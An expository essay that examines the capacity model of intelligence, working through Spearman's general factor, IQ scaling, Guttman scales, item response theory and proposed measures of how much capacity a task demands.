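# Whether general intelligence is a single mental capacity that sets how difficult a task a person can complete

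## The claim and the concepts it uses

People differ in the hardest mental work they can do. One person can follow a proof in advanced mathematics, while another never gets past school algebra. According to the capacity model of intelligence, these differences arise because each person has a certain amount of mental processing capacity (some writers call it mental compute) and each task requires a minimum amount. A person with less than the minimum cannot complete the task. In this model, an IQ score, the result of an intelligence test, is an estimate of a person's capacity.

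Four separate commitments make up the model:

- Each person has a single quantity of capacity, which serves for every kind of mental task.
- Each task has a single capacity demand, on the same scale as people's capacity.
- A person completes a task only if their capacity reaches its demand.
- IQ estimates capacity.

The claim is that a person with capacity *c* can complete a task with demand *d* only if *c* ≥ *d*, and that IQ rises with *c*. Enough capacity doesn't guarantee success. For example, someone with plenty of capacity who never learned Russian can't read a Russian newspaper. So a task's difficulty, meaning how often people fail it for any reason, is not the same as its capacity demand.

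Any of the four commitments could be false while the others hold. People might have separate capacities for words and for shapes. Each person might have a single capacity, but the demand of a task might depend on who is doing it, because a person who knows a shortcut needs less. Capacity and demand might share a scale, but success might become gradually more likely as capacity rises, with no cut-off. Or the other three commitments might be true, but IQ might measure capacity poorly, because schooling and familiarity with tests also raise scores.

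Different evidence bears on each idea in the claim. Whether people and tasks fit on one scale is largely a statistical question, while experiments that change one feature of a task at a time can show what makes it more demanding. The idea of a single capacity depends on why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, on whether working memory (how much a person can hold in mind and work on at once) or mental speed sets the limit, and on whether brains differ in anything like an amount of computing power. The idea of a threshold is weaker if extra time, written notes, helpers or practice regularly let people complete tasks that were too hard for them, and stronger if everyday tasks and jobs turn out to have a minimum level of ability below which people fail.

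### Correlations between tests

A mental test is a set of tasks, such as defining words, completing a visual pattern or repeating digits backwards, with a rule for scoring them. Psychologists compare tests by correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other, and a negative value means that high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other.

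The English psychologist Charles Spearman began the modern study of these correlations in 1904 with *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. At a preparatory school for boys, he compared marks in classics, French, English and mathematics with musical talent and the ability to tell close pitches apart. The four school subjects correlated with one another at 0.71 on average, which is unsurprising, since diligence might help with all of them. But pitch discrimination also correlated with the school subjects, at 0.57 on average, and so did musical talent, at 0.55. The sample was only thirty-three boys, and Spearman's main figures used only the twenty-two who had music lessons. The pattern has nevertheless held up in much larger samples and with very different tests. Scores on nearly all mental tests correlate positively, a finding psychologists call the positive manifold.

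The share of variance that two tests have in common, meaning how much of the spread in one set of scores goes along with the spread in the other, is the square of their correlation. French and English marks in Spearman's data correlated at 0.67, so differences in English account for about 45% of the variance in French. Writers on one rationality forum, explaining general intelligence with the same two subjects, gave the share as 67%, which is the correlation before squaring. This mistake overstates the share by a larger factor when the correlation is lower, since a correlation of 0.3 means a shared variance of only 9%.

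Measurement error also lowers correlations, and Spearman devised a correction that researchers on intelligence still use. He divided the observed correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of each measure's correlation with a repeat of itself. To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, but the man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. The corrected correlation was 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36) = 1.00, as it should be for two people aiming at the same bands. When he applied the correction to children at a village school and to the preparatory boys, he concluded that what the intellectual measures had in common was identical with what the sensory measures had in common, and he wrote of "one great common Intellective Function". He was too confident, because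 two of his corrected values were 1.01 and 1.04, above the maximum possible correlation of 1, and in samples this small the correction magnifies chance errors as well as the true correlation.

### Spearman's equation

Spearman's explanation was that every test score has two ingredients. One is a general factor, *g*, which is the same for a given person on every test. The other is specific to the test. In *The Abilities of Man* (1927) he put this as an equation, which in words is:

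score = loading × *g* + specific part

A test's loading is its correlation with *g*. Tests of reasoning and vocabulary usually have high loadings, while tests of rote memory usually have lower ones.

Suppose one test has a loading of 0.8 and another a loading of 0.6. Put all the scores in standard units, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. In the first test *g* accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variance, which leaves 36% for the specific part *s*₁, and the weight on that part is √0.36 = 0.6. The same steps for the second test give a weight of 0.8 on *s*₂:

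first score = 0.8*g* + 0.6*s*₁

second score = 0.6*g* + 0.8*s*₂

When two scores are in standard units, their correlation is the average across people of one score times the other. This product has four terms. The *g*² term averages 0.8 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.48, and the other three average zero because *g* and the two specific parts vary independently. So the tests should correlate at 0.48. Spearman's imaginary table includes this case, with a completion test and a memory test.

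The equation also shows how much test scores depend on things other than *g*. A person one standard deviation above average in *g* should score 0.8 standard deviations higher on the first test than a person of average *g*. But if the specific parts follow a bell curve, the person of average *g* will still score higher about 17% of the time on the first test and about 30% of the time on the second. An advocate of the capacity model has to explain those results by something other than capacity, such as knowledge, practice or a good day. If separate mental capacities explain some of them, the claim that there is a single capacity is false.

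Spearman could check whether one general factor was enough. If every correlation is the product of two loadings, then for any four tests *a*, *b*, *p* and *q*, the correlation of *a* with *p* times that of *b* with *q* must equal the correlation of *a* with *q* times that of *b* with *p*, because both products contain the same four loadings. In his imaginary table, for example, 0.80 × 0.09 and 0.30 × 0.24 both equal 0.072. Real tests broke this rule when they were too similar. Crossing out every *a* on a page and crossing out every *e* had more in common than *g*, and so did marks in Latin grammar and Latin translation, partly because some of the children had been learning Latin for longer. Spearman called these overlaps group factors and thought they were surprisingly scarce, but later researchers found a great many.

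Spearman was careful at first about what the mathematics had established. He wrote that the general factor, *g*, was "not any concrete thing but only a value or magnitude", and he compared defining it by its place in the correlations to betting on a card without looking at its face. The capacity model makes a further claim, that *g* reflects the amount of something people have and that this amount limits what they can do. The positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among mental tests, is compatible with this model but also with rival explanations in which no single quantity exists.

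### IQ and the layers of ability

Nobody can observe *g* directly, so test makers estimate it by giving many different tests and adding up the scores. In the equation, *g* affects every score in the same direction. The specific parts raise some scores and lower others, which means they largely cancel in the sum. If ten tests each have a loading of 0.6 and have only *g* in common, their sum correlates with *g* at about 0.92, compared with 0.6 for any one of them.

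Test makers then convert the total to an IQ. They give the battery to a large sample that represents the population, usually within an age band, and rank the totals. They assign each rank the number it would have on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A person who does better than 84% of the sample gets 115, and a person who does better than about 98% gets 130. An IQ is therefore a rank expressed as a number. It has no true zero, so an IQ of 130 does not mean 1.3 times the capacity of an IQ of 100, and IQs alone can't support claims that one person has two or ten times the capacity of another. The threshold rule doesn't depend on such ratios, because it requires only that people and tasks can be placed in one common order.

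Some abilities are broader than those measured by a single test but narrower than *g*. The psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed the best-known pair in the early 1940s. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason through new problems, and crystallised intelligence is what a person has learned, such as vocabulary and general information. Others include spatial reasoning, memory and speed of processing. People who are strong in one of these abilities tend to be strong in the others, so most psychologists arrange them in a hierarchy, with narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities above them and *g* at the top. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports wide consensus on this arrangement by the centenary of Spearman's paper. It adds that specific abilities improve long-range forecasts of important social outcomes beyond what *g* can do alone. This is a problem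 for a strict one-number model but doesn't rule it out, since a person's specific abilities may reflect their interests and practice.

### Energy, connections and compute

The idea that intelligence might be an amount of something is about as old as *g*. By 1927 Spearman had proposed that it was an amount of what he called mental energy. He started from the fact that mental activities compete with one another. A person can see only about half a dozen marbles clearly at a glance, and strong emotion drives out thought. In an experiment by the psychophysicist Alfred Lehmann, people pulled against a device that recorded their strength while they did sums in their heads, and the pull weakened by roughly a fifth whether it was strong or weak at first. Lehmann noticed that water drawn through different pipes from one reservoir follows the same law. Spearman inferred a common supply of energy to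 explain *g*, and a set of "engines", probably separate neural systems, to explain the specific parts.

The argument is weakest where it moves from limits within one person to differences between people. Experiments like Lehmann's show that each person has a limited supply of mental energy to divide among simultaneous activities. They don't show that some people have a larger supply than others, let alone that these differences make test scores correlate. Spearman offered the energy as a hypothesis that fitted the facts, and told objectors to say only that the mind behaves "as if" it existed.

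The American psychologist E. L. Thorndike wrote in *Intelligence and Its Measurement* (1921) that the idea of one general power deciding a person's ability in every intellectual task contradicted everything psychologists knew. He said that the best child in a thousand at multiplying two-digit numbers mentally will not be the best at verbal puzzles, and he expected this to hold even among children with identical training. He thought an intelligence test score would predict book learning rather accurately, thinking about machines or crops less accurately, and dealings with other people perhaps less accurately still.

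Yet a few years later Thorndike's own group came close to the capacity model. *The Measurement of Intelligence*, by Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues, split intellect into three measurable things: level (how hard a task a person can do), range (how many tasks of a given difficulty they can do) and speed. They considered level the most important because nothing else can substitute for it. When they ranked tasks by difficulty, they assumed that success depends largely on how much intellect a person has, and that people use nearly all of theirs on the hardest tasks they can master. They did not assume, though, that someone who succeeds at a hard task can do every easier one. Anyone who can jump a six-foot bar can surely jump a lower one, but intellectual tasks are too varied and specialised for the same inference to be safe.

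Thorndike and colleagues then measured how closely level, range and speed correlate, using sentence completions, arithmetic, vocabulary and the understanding of written directions. Level and range correlated at 0.91 or higher in group after group, so people who could do harder items could also do more of the items at a given level. The correlation is partly due to computing both scores from the same answers, and Thorndike and colleagues expected lower figures if questions about pictures, music and art replaced some of the verbal ones. Speed correlated with level at only 0.40 among 63 university students, and the researchers advised against giving it much weight in intelligence tests.

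Thorndike thought that a higher intellect has more connections. The National Academy of Sciences (2024) biographical memoir of him traces this idea to his 1901 work on monkeys, which led him to think that monkeys are superior to cats, and humans to monkeys, because they form associations more easily. By the 1920s he was applying the idea to differences between people, holding that the quality of an intellect depends on how many connections it has. In Indiana University's summary of his view, people of higher intellect form more of these bonds and form them more easily, with genes setting the potential and experience supplying the content. Connections are a looser kind of quantity than Spearman's energy, which is available for any task. Two people with equally many connections may have different ones, and so may succeed at different tasks.

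Writers on rationality forums have recently restated the idea in terms of compute, and some have estimated how many IQ points a tenfold increase in compute would correspond to. Compute can be used for any task, like the energy in one earlier version of the idea, and a researcher might hope to count it in brain tissue, like the connections in the other.

The same forums also use "general intelligence" to mean whatever lets humans, unlike chimpanzees, learn to build dams, prove theorems and launch spacecraft without an instinct for any of them. This sense is easy to confuse with *g*, the general factor, which summarizes differences among humans. The forum writers draw a comparison with flight, in which someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up at all and can ignore why one pigeon is faster than another. The capacity model, like the question about pigeons, concerns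 differences within a species. Even a complete account of what separates humans from chimpanzees would not settle whether one human outperforms another by having more of the same thing.

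## A single scale for people and tasks

The capacity model puts people and tasks on one scale, and so does a standard definition of mental ability. The definition comes from the American psychologist John Carroll's 1993 survey of human abilities, for which he reanalysed hundreds of studies of test scores. Gottfredson quotes it in *g Theory*. Carroll wrote that people differ in an ability when they succeed at different levels of difficulty on a defined class of tasks, on an occasion when all conditions seem favourable.

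This definition contains the threshold idea, which Carroll had stated explicitly a few years earlier in a chapter of *The Influence of Cognitive Psychology on Testing* (1987), edited by Ronning, Glover and colleagues. He proposed that any ability can be defined by each person's threshold on a series of tasks that run from easy to hard. His proposal is weaker than the capacity model because it covers one class of tasks at a time, so a person could have a high threshold for vocabulary and a low one for mental rotation.

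Carroll's thresholds are also gradual. His clearest example is a test of musical pitch in which about 1,100 college students heard pairs of tones and judged whether the second was higher or lower than the first. There were ten sets of ten pairs, and the tones differed by 30 hertz (about a semitone) in the easiest set and half a hertz in the hardest. Guessing gives 50% correct, so Carroll put the threshold at 75%, halfway between chance and a perfect score. The best tenth of the students reached it when the tones were about 1.25 hertz apart, and the worst tenth needed about 20 hertz. In every tenth, performance fell gradually towards chance as the tones came closer together. Some of that gradualness may come from averaging, since averaging sharp cut-offs at slightly different points produces a slope. Carroll nevertheless believed that the slope was characteristic of the ability and that a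 better recording with many more items would hardly change it.

### Passing every easier task

In the strict version of the capacity model, each person has one capacity and each task has one demand, so anyone who passes a task must also pass every less demanding one. Psychologists call a set of tasks with this property a Guttman scale, after the American psychometrician Louis Guttman. The Scottish educational psychologist David Walker had described the same property in the 1930s. He called such tests "unig" and all others "hig", from higgledy-piggledy. *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* quotes an arithmetic example in which a correct subtraction implies a correct addition but not a correct multiplication.

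On a Guttman scale, the results form a staircase:

| | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Long division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Person 2 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Person 3 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Person 4 | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Four tasks allow 16 patterns of pass and fail, but a Guttman scale permits only five: the four in the table and failing every task. With ten tasks, it permits 11 of 1,024 patterns.

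On a Guttman scale, anyone who answers a question correctly also answers every easier one correctly. Real answers often break this rule because people slip on easy questions, guess hard ones correctly, or happen to know the one fact a hard question needs. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo concludes in *I.G.* (2018) that the Guttman scale generally fails for practical sets of test items. Even arithmetic has exceptions, because someone who can't add can still multiply by zero or one.

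Psychologists measure how badly a test breaks the rule by counting Guttman errors, in which a person passes the harder of two items and fails the easier. The usual index, *H*, is 1 when there are no errors and 0 when there are as many as there would be if the items were unrelated. In *A Mokken Scale Analysis of the Last Series*, Myszkowski (2020) calculated an *H* of 0.469 for the last twelve puzzles of Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a widely used test of general mental ability in which people complete visual patterns. He considered this satisfactory. So even a well-made intelligence test, with puzzles all of one kind, produced about 53% as many errors as twelve unrelated puzzles would have.

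### From a cut-off to a curve

Item response theory replaces the cut-off with a probability. It is a family of statistical models for the chance that a person of a given ability passes a given item, and surveys of adult literacy use it to put people and everyday tasks on one scale. The simplest member is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

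Here θ is the person's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, both in units called logits. When the two are equal, the person has a 50% chance of passing the item. A person one logit above the item passes 73% of the time, and a person two logits above passes 88% of the time. Chess ratings use a formula of the same form, with the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty.

Items also differ in how sharply they separate people. The two-parameter model allows for this with a slope, *a*:

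chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

A third parameter, which Carroll included in his version, sets a floor for lucky guesses.

Suppose an item has a difficulty of IQ 115 and a slope of 1.3 per standard deviation of IQ. Someone with an IQ of 100 is one standard deviation below that difficulty, so their chance of solving the item is 1 / (1 + e^1.3) = 1 / 4.67, or 21%. The chance is 50% at IQ 115 and 79% at IQ 130. It reaches 90% when a(θ − b) = 2.2, which is 1.7 standard deviations above the item's difficulty, and falls to 10% equally far below it. The chance therefore rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, from roughly 90 to 140, whereas with a strict threshold it would jump at a single IQ.

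If the ability is *g*, an item's slope can be converted into its loading on *g*. Dividing 1.3 by 1.7, the usual conversion factor, gives 0.76, and the loading is 0.76 / √(1 + 0.76²) = 0.61. This means *g* accounts for about 37% of the differences in how well people do on this item. For the chance of success to rise from 10% to 90% within 15 IQ points, the slope would have to be 4.4, which corresponds to a loading of 0.93. That would be extraordinarily high for a single item.

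The curve is still compatible with strict thresholds. A 21% chance at IQ 100 might mean that 21 in every hundred people at that level can reliably do the item and the other 79 can't. Each person would then have a sharp cut-off, but its position would depend on general ability plus whatever else the item draws on, so general capacity alone would not decide who passes. Alternatively, each person at IQ 100 might pass 21% of items like this one because their performance varies from moment to moment. Hernández-Orallo describes how the psychometrician James Lumsden modelled such a "tremor" in ability. A fixed capacity with wandering attention would produce much the same results. One attempt at each item in a single sitting isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

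The model also predicts how often people will break the Guttman rule. If a second item has the same slope and a difficulty at IQ 100, then among people who pass exactly one of the two items, the odds of having passed the harder one are e^−1.3, or 0.27 to 1, so about 21% of them break the rule. Ability cancels out of this calculation, so the figure is the same at IQ 90 and IQ 140. Items with equal slopes always have this property, which is why a person's total score on them carries all the information in their answers about their ability.

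### Long tasks

A simple calculation suggests that long tasks have only slightly sharper thresholds than short ones, even though a small weakness has more chances to cause a failure. Suppose that a task has ten equally difficult steps, that the person must get every step right, and that, for a person of given ability, succeeding at one step doesn't change the chance of succeeding at the next. The chance of completing the task is then the chance of completing one step, raised to the tenth power.

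To have a 50% chance of completing the whole ten-step task, a person needs a 93.3% chance on each step, since 0.933^10 = 0.5. In logits that is ln(0.933 / 0.067) = 2.6, so the whole task is 2.6 logits harder than any of its steps. For a 10% chance on the whole task, the person's ability must be 1.35 logits above the difficulty of each step, and for a 90% chance, 4.55 logits above it. Going from a 10% to a 90% chance therefore takes 3.2 logits of ability on the whole task, compared with 4.4 on a single step.

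| Steps | Added difficulty (logits) | 10% to 90% band (logits) | Band in IQ points, at slope 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.4 | 51 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 37 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 36 |

Adding steps makes a task of this kind much harder but doesn't give it a sharp threshold. Beyond ten steps the band hardly narrows, and it never gets narrower than about 3.08 logits, because each extra step moves the curve along the scale and leaves its shape nearly unchanged. If each step is the item from the earlier example, with a difficulty at IQ 115, the ten-step task has its 50% point at about IQ 145. A person at IQ 131 would still finish it one time in ten, and a person at IQ 167 would fail one time in ten.

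Steps in real projects are rarely independent. A person who understands the plan of a proof tends to get most of its steps right, and in the extreme case where one cause decides every step, completing ten steps is no harder than completing one. People also notice failed steps and redo them if they have time. One theory of why *g* exists also involves multiplying chances, because it holds that a test item requires several different mental processes to succeed together.

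The curve is sharper when a task tolerates some mistakes. If a task has eleven independent steps and needs only six of them to be correct, the band shrinks to about 1.5 logits, or 18 IQ points at the same slope. Adding up the many items of a test sharpens the curve in the same way.

### What one scale requires

People and tasks fit on one scale only under certain conditions:

- For every task, success becomes more likely as ability rises.
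- The tasks have the same order of difficulty for everyone.
- Among people of equal ability, passing one task doesn't help predict passing another.

Researchers can check the first condition by grouping people by their total score and plotting how often each group passes each item. In his chapter, Carroll describes an exception in fifteen vocabulary questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, answered by 1,920 people in five groups. Each question had five choices, so guessing would give 20% correct. On most of the harder questions the low-scoring groups fell below 20%, and the group just above the bottom tended to do worst. Carroll suggested that these people knew just enough to be tempted by a wrong answer, while the lowest group guessed. A strict threshold doesn't allow a little more ability to make success less likely, but the effect comes from multiple-choice questions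 and might disappear if people had to write their own answers.

The second condition fails whenever items have different slopes. Suppose item A has a difficulty at IQ 100 and a shallow slope of 0.5, while item B has a difficulty at IQ 107.5 and a steep slope of 2. At IQ 85, people pass A 38% of the time and B only 5% of the time, so B is much harder. At IQ 130, they pass A 73% of the time and B 95% of the time, so A is harder. The curves cross at IQ 110. This is a serious problem for the idea of capacity demand, because which item demands more depends on who is attempting it. The two-parameter model can describe such items well, so a good fit to that model is no evidence that tasks have a single order of demand.

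Individuals can also depart from the common order. Hernández-Orallo discusses a family of statistics that flag people whose answers don't fit it, such as a weak student who copied the answers to several hard questions from a stronger neighbour, or a very able student who misread easy questions because English was a foreign language to them.

The third condition rules out any correlation between items that remains after ability has been taken into account. Spearman's group factors were correlations of this kind. They are hard to check for because pass-or-fail items of unequal difficulty have low correlations even when they measure exactly the same thing. If 90% of people pass one item and 10% pass another, the highest correlation the pair can have is 0.11, even on a perfect Guttman scale. Factor analysis may then group the items by difficulty and present the groups as different abilities.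 In 1941 the psychologist J. P. Guilford concluded that the pitch test measured three separate abilities, but Carroll later showed that statistical artefacts had misled him and that the test measures essentially one. The *H* index avoids this problem by dividing each correlation by the highest value it could take.

Narrow tests often come close to meeting all three conditions. Myszkowski found satisfactory independence among the twelve Raven puzzles and general support for the same order of difficulty at different levels of ability. But a shared format doesn't guarantee this. When 496 people attempted 23 mazes of one type, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the differences in their results, though the figure is low partly because pass-or-fail items correlate weakly with one another.

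A single scale is a good approximation for tasks of one kind but a much rougher one for intellectual tasks in general. Carroll's reanalyses found that, on average, only about half of what a test shares with other tests came from broad factors such as *g*. The other half came from narrower factors, such as spatial relations or word fluency. He reasoned that a task's difficulty usually has at least two sources as well, and suspected that this flattens the curves. He also listed complications his method did not yet handle, such as people using different strategies for the same task or happening to have learned different things.

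### The spacing of the scale

Even where the conditions hold, the distances on the scale may mean little. Test makers convert ranks into IQs using a bell curve they chose, so the gap from 85 to 100 equals the gap from 130 to 145 only by definition. Item response theory instead estimates distances from people's answers, but the estimates depend on the shape assumed for the curve relating ability to the chance of a correct answer.

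The Rasch model can be rewritten to show this. Replace θ with a new measure of ability, *A* = e^θ, and replace *b* with a new measure of difficulty, *D* = e^b. The chance of passing becomes:

chance of passing = A / (A + D)

The two versions give identical chances of success for every person on every item, so no set of answers could favour one over the other. But they space people differently. If 15 IQ points correspond to 1.3 logits, *A* is 0.27 at IQ 85, 1 at IQ 100, 13.5 at IQ 130 and 49.4 at IQ 145. The gap from 130 to 145 is then about 49 times as large as the gap from 85 to 100 when measured in *A*, although the two gaps are equal in logits.

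*Measurement and Mind*, a critique of measurement in psychology, concludes that Rasch scaling assigns people numbers with equal intervals but supports only claims about order in the mental attribute itself. It compares the problem to one with early thermometers. The Dutch physician Herman Boerhaave owned two made by Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit, one filled with mercury and the other with alcohol, and they gave different readings at the same temperature. The liquids expand at different rates when heated, and nobody could tell which expanded evenly without already having a reliable thermometer. Physicists eventually solved the problem with better theory and instruments, but psychologists have no comparable theory of capacity.

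The strict capacity model has more trouble here than models with gradual curves. The distances in a Rasch analysis come from how often people fail items below their level and pass items above it. Under the strict model this would never happen, and the data would form a perfect Guttman pattern. Winsteps' *No non-extreme persons/items*, a help page for Rasch software, explains that data in this pattern contain information only about order, and that the software can't analyse them in the usual way. *Measurement and Mind* discusses this difficulty as the Rasch paradox. An advocate of strict thresholds therefore can't use the distances as evidence of how much capacity people have.

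The psychologist Joel Michell has complained more broadly that his colleagues assume mental attributes are quantities without testing the assumption. Defenders of item response theory reply that they routinely test their models against data. Each model includes the assumption of quantity, so a bad fit counts against that assumption together with the model's others. At least one class of these models can also be stated in the formal theory of measurement that Michell recommends. This answers the charge that nobody tests anything, but it doesn't settle the spacing of the scale, because the rewritten Rasch model passes or fails every such test along with the original.

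Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change anyone's rank, as long as higher values stay higher, so it doesn't affect the threshold rule. But the claim that tenfold compute is equivalent to some number of IQ points depends on the distances between values. To support it, a researcher would have to measure capacity by some means other than test scores.

### How high and how evenly

A score on a common scale shows roughly how far up a person can reach, but it says little about how evenly they succeed below that point. Hernández-Orallo proposed measuring the two separately. He plots the share of tasks a person passes at each level of difficulty and takes the area under the curve as the person's capability. A second number, the spread, describes how far the curve is from a clean step:

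spread = √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of the tasks passed − capability))

Generality is 1 divided by the spread. Suppose one person passes every task up to difficulty 10 and none above it. Their capability is 10 and the average difficulty of the tasks they pass is 5, so their spread is √(10 × 0) = 0. Another person passes half of the tasks at every level up to difficulty 20. Their capability is also 10, but the average difficulty of the tasks they pass is 10, so their spread is √(10 × 10) = 10. Both could get the same ordinary score, but only the first fits the strict capacity model. For a curve with the slope of 1.3 used earlier, the spread is about 21 IQ points.

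The measure doesn't depend on how other people perform, provided that difficulty is based on features of the task itself. In 2021 he and several colleagues applied it to the 496 people who attempted the mazes, basing difficulty on features such as a maze's size and the number of steps it needed. They rescaled generality to run from −1 to 1. A person who succeeds equally often at every difficulty gets 0, and a person who always succeeds up to some difficulty and always fails beyond it gets 1. The average was 0.31, and about 13% of people scored below zero because they tended to fail more on the easier mazes. Generality had almost no correlation with capability (0.03).

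Another comparison used 35 letter-series completion puzzles, with difficulty based on how much computation it takes to generate each series. The 48 participants averaged 0.45, and the more capable ones tended to be somewhat more even, with a correlation of 0.36. Two simple programs that looked for arithmetic progressions did very well overall but less evenly than most participants. They solved some difficult series that followed such a pattern and failed easy ones that followed a different pattern.

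These averages lie between the strict model's clean step and no relation to difficulty. Part of the gap from the strict model is probably luck, because with only 23 mazes, one careless slip on an easy maze makes a person's results look uneven. The difficulty measure could also contribute. If the researchers misjudged what makes a maze hard, they would have put some mazes in the wrong order, and even a person with a perfectly sharp threshold would have appeared to succeed and fail erratically.

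## What makes a task demand more capacity

If the only sign that a task demands a lot of capacity is that many people fail it, then its demand can't explain the failures. The capacity model needs a measure of demand that can be calculated from the task before anyone attempts it. The maze research used such a measure, based on a maze's size and number of steps, but it doesn't apply to proofs or crosswords. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several measures that apply more widely.

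### Counting schemes

Around 1970 the developmental psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone proposed a theory that closely resembles the capacity model. It measures both people and tasks in schemes, where a scheme is a piece of knowledge or a procedure that a person can bring to mind as a whole. A person's mental capacity is the number of schemes they can keep active at once by effort, and a task's mental demand is the number it requires them to keep active. In the theory, average capacity is three schemes at age seven and rises by one about every two years until it reaches seven at 15 or 16.

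To find a task's demand, a researcher writes out reasoning that solves it and counts the schemes. Pascual-Leone and Johnson (2021), in *Mental Attention, Intelligence, and Consciousness*, do this for a puzzle about wine and water. Someone moves a spoonful of wine into a glass of water, then moves a spoonful of the mixture back into the wine. The puzzle is whether there is now more wine in the water or more water in the wine. The amounts are equal, though it is tempting to answer that there is more wine in the water, because the first spoonful was pure wine and the second was a mixture. Suppose the glass held 90 ml of water and the spoon holds 10 ml. After the first move the glass is one-tenth wine, so the returning spoonful contains 1 ml of wine and 9 ml of water. That leaves 9 ml of wine in the water and puts 9 ml of water in the wine.

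Pascual-Leone and Johnson's count has three parts:

- The two spoonfuls are the same size (one scheme).
- The wine left in the water is the first spoonful less the wine that came back (two schemes).
- The water now in the wine is the second spoonful less the wine it contained (three schemes).

The total is six, the capacity of an average 13-year-old, and Pascual-Leone and Johnson place the puzzle out of reach before early adolescence.

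The second part counts as two schemes rather than three on the assumption that the person worked it out earlier and has partly merged its pieces. Without this assumption the total would presumably be seven, which would raise the expected age by about two years. A shorter solution takes perhaps three schemes. The wine glass ends up with as much liquid as it had at the start, so the water in it must equal the missing wine, which is in the other glass. A seven-year-old should be able to hold three schemes, although few would think of this solution. The puzzle's demand therefore depends on which line of reasoning a researcher chooses to count.

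A person's knowledge matters too. According to Pascual-Leone and Johnson, stable stages of development appear reliably only in misleading tasks, where the person must make an effort to overrule a first impression. They add that whether a task is misleading depends on what the person already knows, so the wine puzzle may take no effort for someone who has seen it before.

The scale is also coarse, and an average person reaches the top of it in mid-adolescence, so it distinguishes poorly among adults. Pascual-Leone and Johnson themselves separate the intelligence that grows with age from the kind that ordinary IQ tests measure. *Measurement of mental attention* (Howard, Johnson and Pascual-Leone, 2013) treats mental capacity as one component of performance on standard intelligence tests, which is a weaker claim than the capacity model makes.

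### Relating several variables at once

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed that a task's demand depends on how many interacting variables a person must handle in parallel. For example, if the money people have determines which restaurant they choose, the relation has two variables, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more to people with plenty of money, three variables interact. If hunger changes the effect of both, there are four.

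A task demands only as much capacity as its most complex step. Counting the peas in a box may take hundreds of steps, but none of them needs much capacity. Halford and colleagues discuss a short puzzle that needs more: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Five days after the day before yesterday is three days from now, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. The sums are trivial, but the solver first has to relate several days to one another to find out which sums to do. Halford and colleagues note that people feel the load most while planning the procedure.

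People can reduce the load in two ways. They can divide a task into smaller steps and do them in turn, which Halford and colleagues call segmentation. They can also treat several variables as one, but then they can't see how those variables relate to each other. Someone who thinks of speed as a single number can easily compare two cars, but has to think about distance and time separately to work out how speed changes if the same trip takes twice as long.

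Halford and colleagues concluded from studies of working memory that adults have a soft limit of about one four-variable relation at a time. Testing this limit requires problems that people can't break into smaller parts, so the team used statistical interactions. For example, coffee might help people more if they slept badly, which is a two-way interaction. That difference might be larger in the morning than in the evening, which makes it three-way, and the gap between morning and evening might depend on age, which makes it four-way. Averaging over any one of the variables erases the interaction, so the solver has to consider them all together.

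*How many variables can humans process?* (2005) describes an experiment in which participants interpreted graphs of interactions between variables. They were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way interactions. The University of Queensland (2005) reported that their confidence fell as well, and warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task, which demands less capacity, and make the wrong decision.

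A limit near four also appears in research on storage. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the capacity of a central memory store at three to five meaningful items in young adults. The two limits may have different causes, since Halford and colleagues argue that holding information for later is partly distinct from processing it. Either way, a measure that counts whole variables can separate a three-way interaction from a five-way one, but it has too few steps in that range to easily place adults with IQs of 100, 115 and 130 at three different points.

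Test designers can vary complexity more finely. In Jastrzębski, Ociepka and Chuderski's *Graph Mapping* (2022), people see two networks of dots and lines that have the same structure but look different, and must find which dots correspond. People make more errors as the networks become more complex, and designers can produce items from trivial to extremely difficult. People also make more errors when the two networks look less alike, even though the structure is the same.

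### Simulating an intelligence test

A typical problem in Raven's matrices is a grid of figures with one missing, and the figures in each row follow several rules at once. For example, the shape might stay the same across the row while the number of lines inside it increases by one from each figure to the next. Solving these problems requires little acquired knowledge, so the test is useful for studying what makes one reasoning problem harder than another.

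The best-known answer is the number of rules a person must work out to solve a problem. In *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990) counted the rules in each problem from the Raven test, including repeated uses of the same rule. This count explained 57% of the variation in how often people solved the problems. Goldhammer, Naumann and Greiff (2015) also found that people solved problems with more rules less often, in a study of 230 people who took a computerised version of the harder Raven test.

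Carpenter and colleagues also wrote two computer programs to solve the problems. Both worked from coded descriptions of the figures rather than images. They looked for corresponding features across a row, moved these into a working memory and checked which rules fitted. FAIRAVEN solved 23 of 34 problems, matching the median college student in the sample. BETTERAVEN solved 32, about as many as the best students.

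BETTERAVEN differed from FAIRAVEN in two main ways. It could find a more abstract rule, in which a feature appears in two of the three figures in a row and is absent from the third. It also had a goal monitor, which tracked the program's goals, took up one rule at a time and returned to an earlier goal when an attempt failed. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that people who score high on the test differ from others mainly in their ability to induce abstract relations and to manage many goals in working memory.

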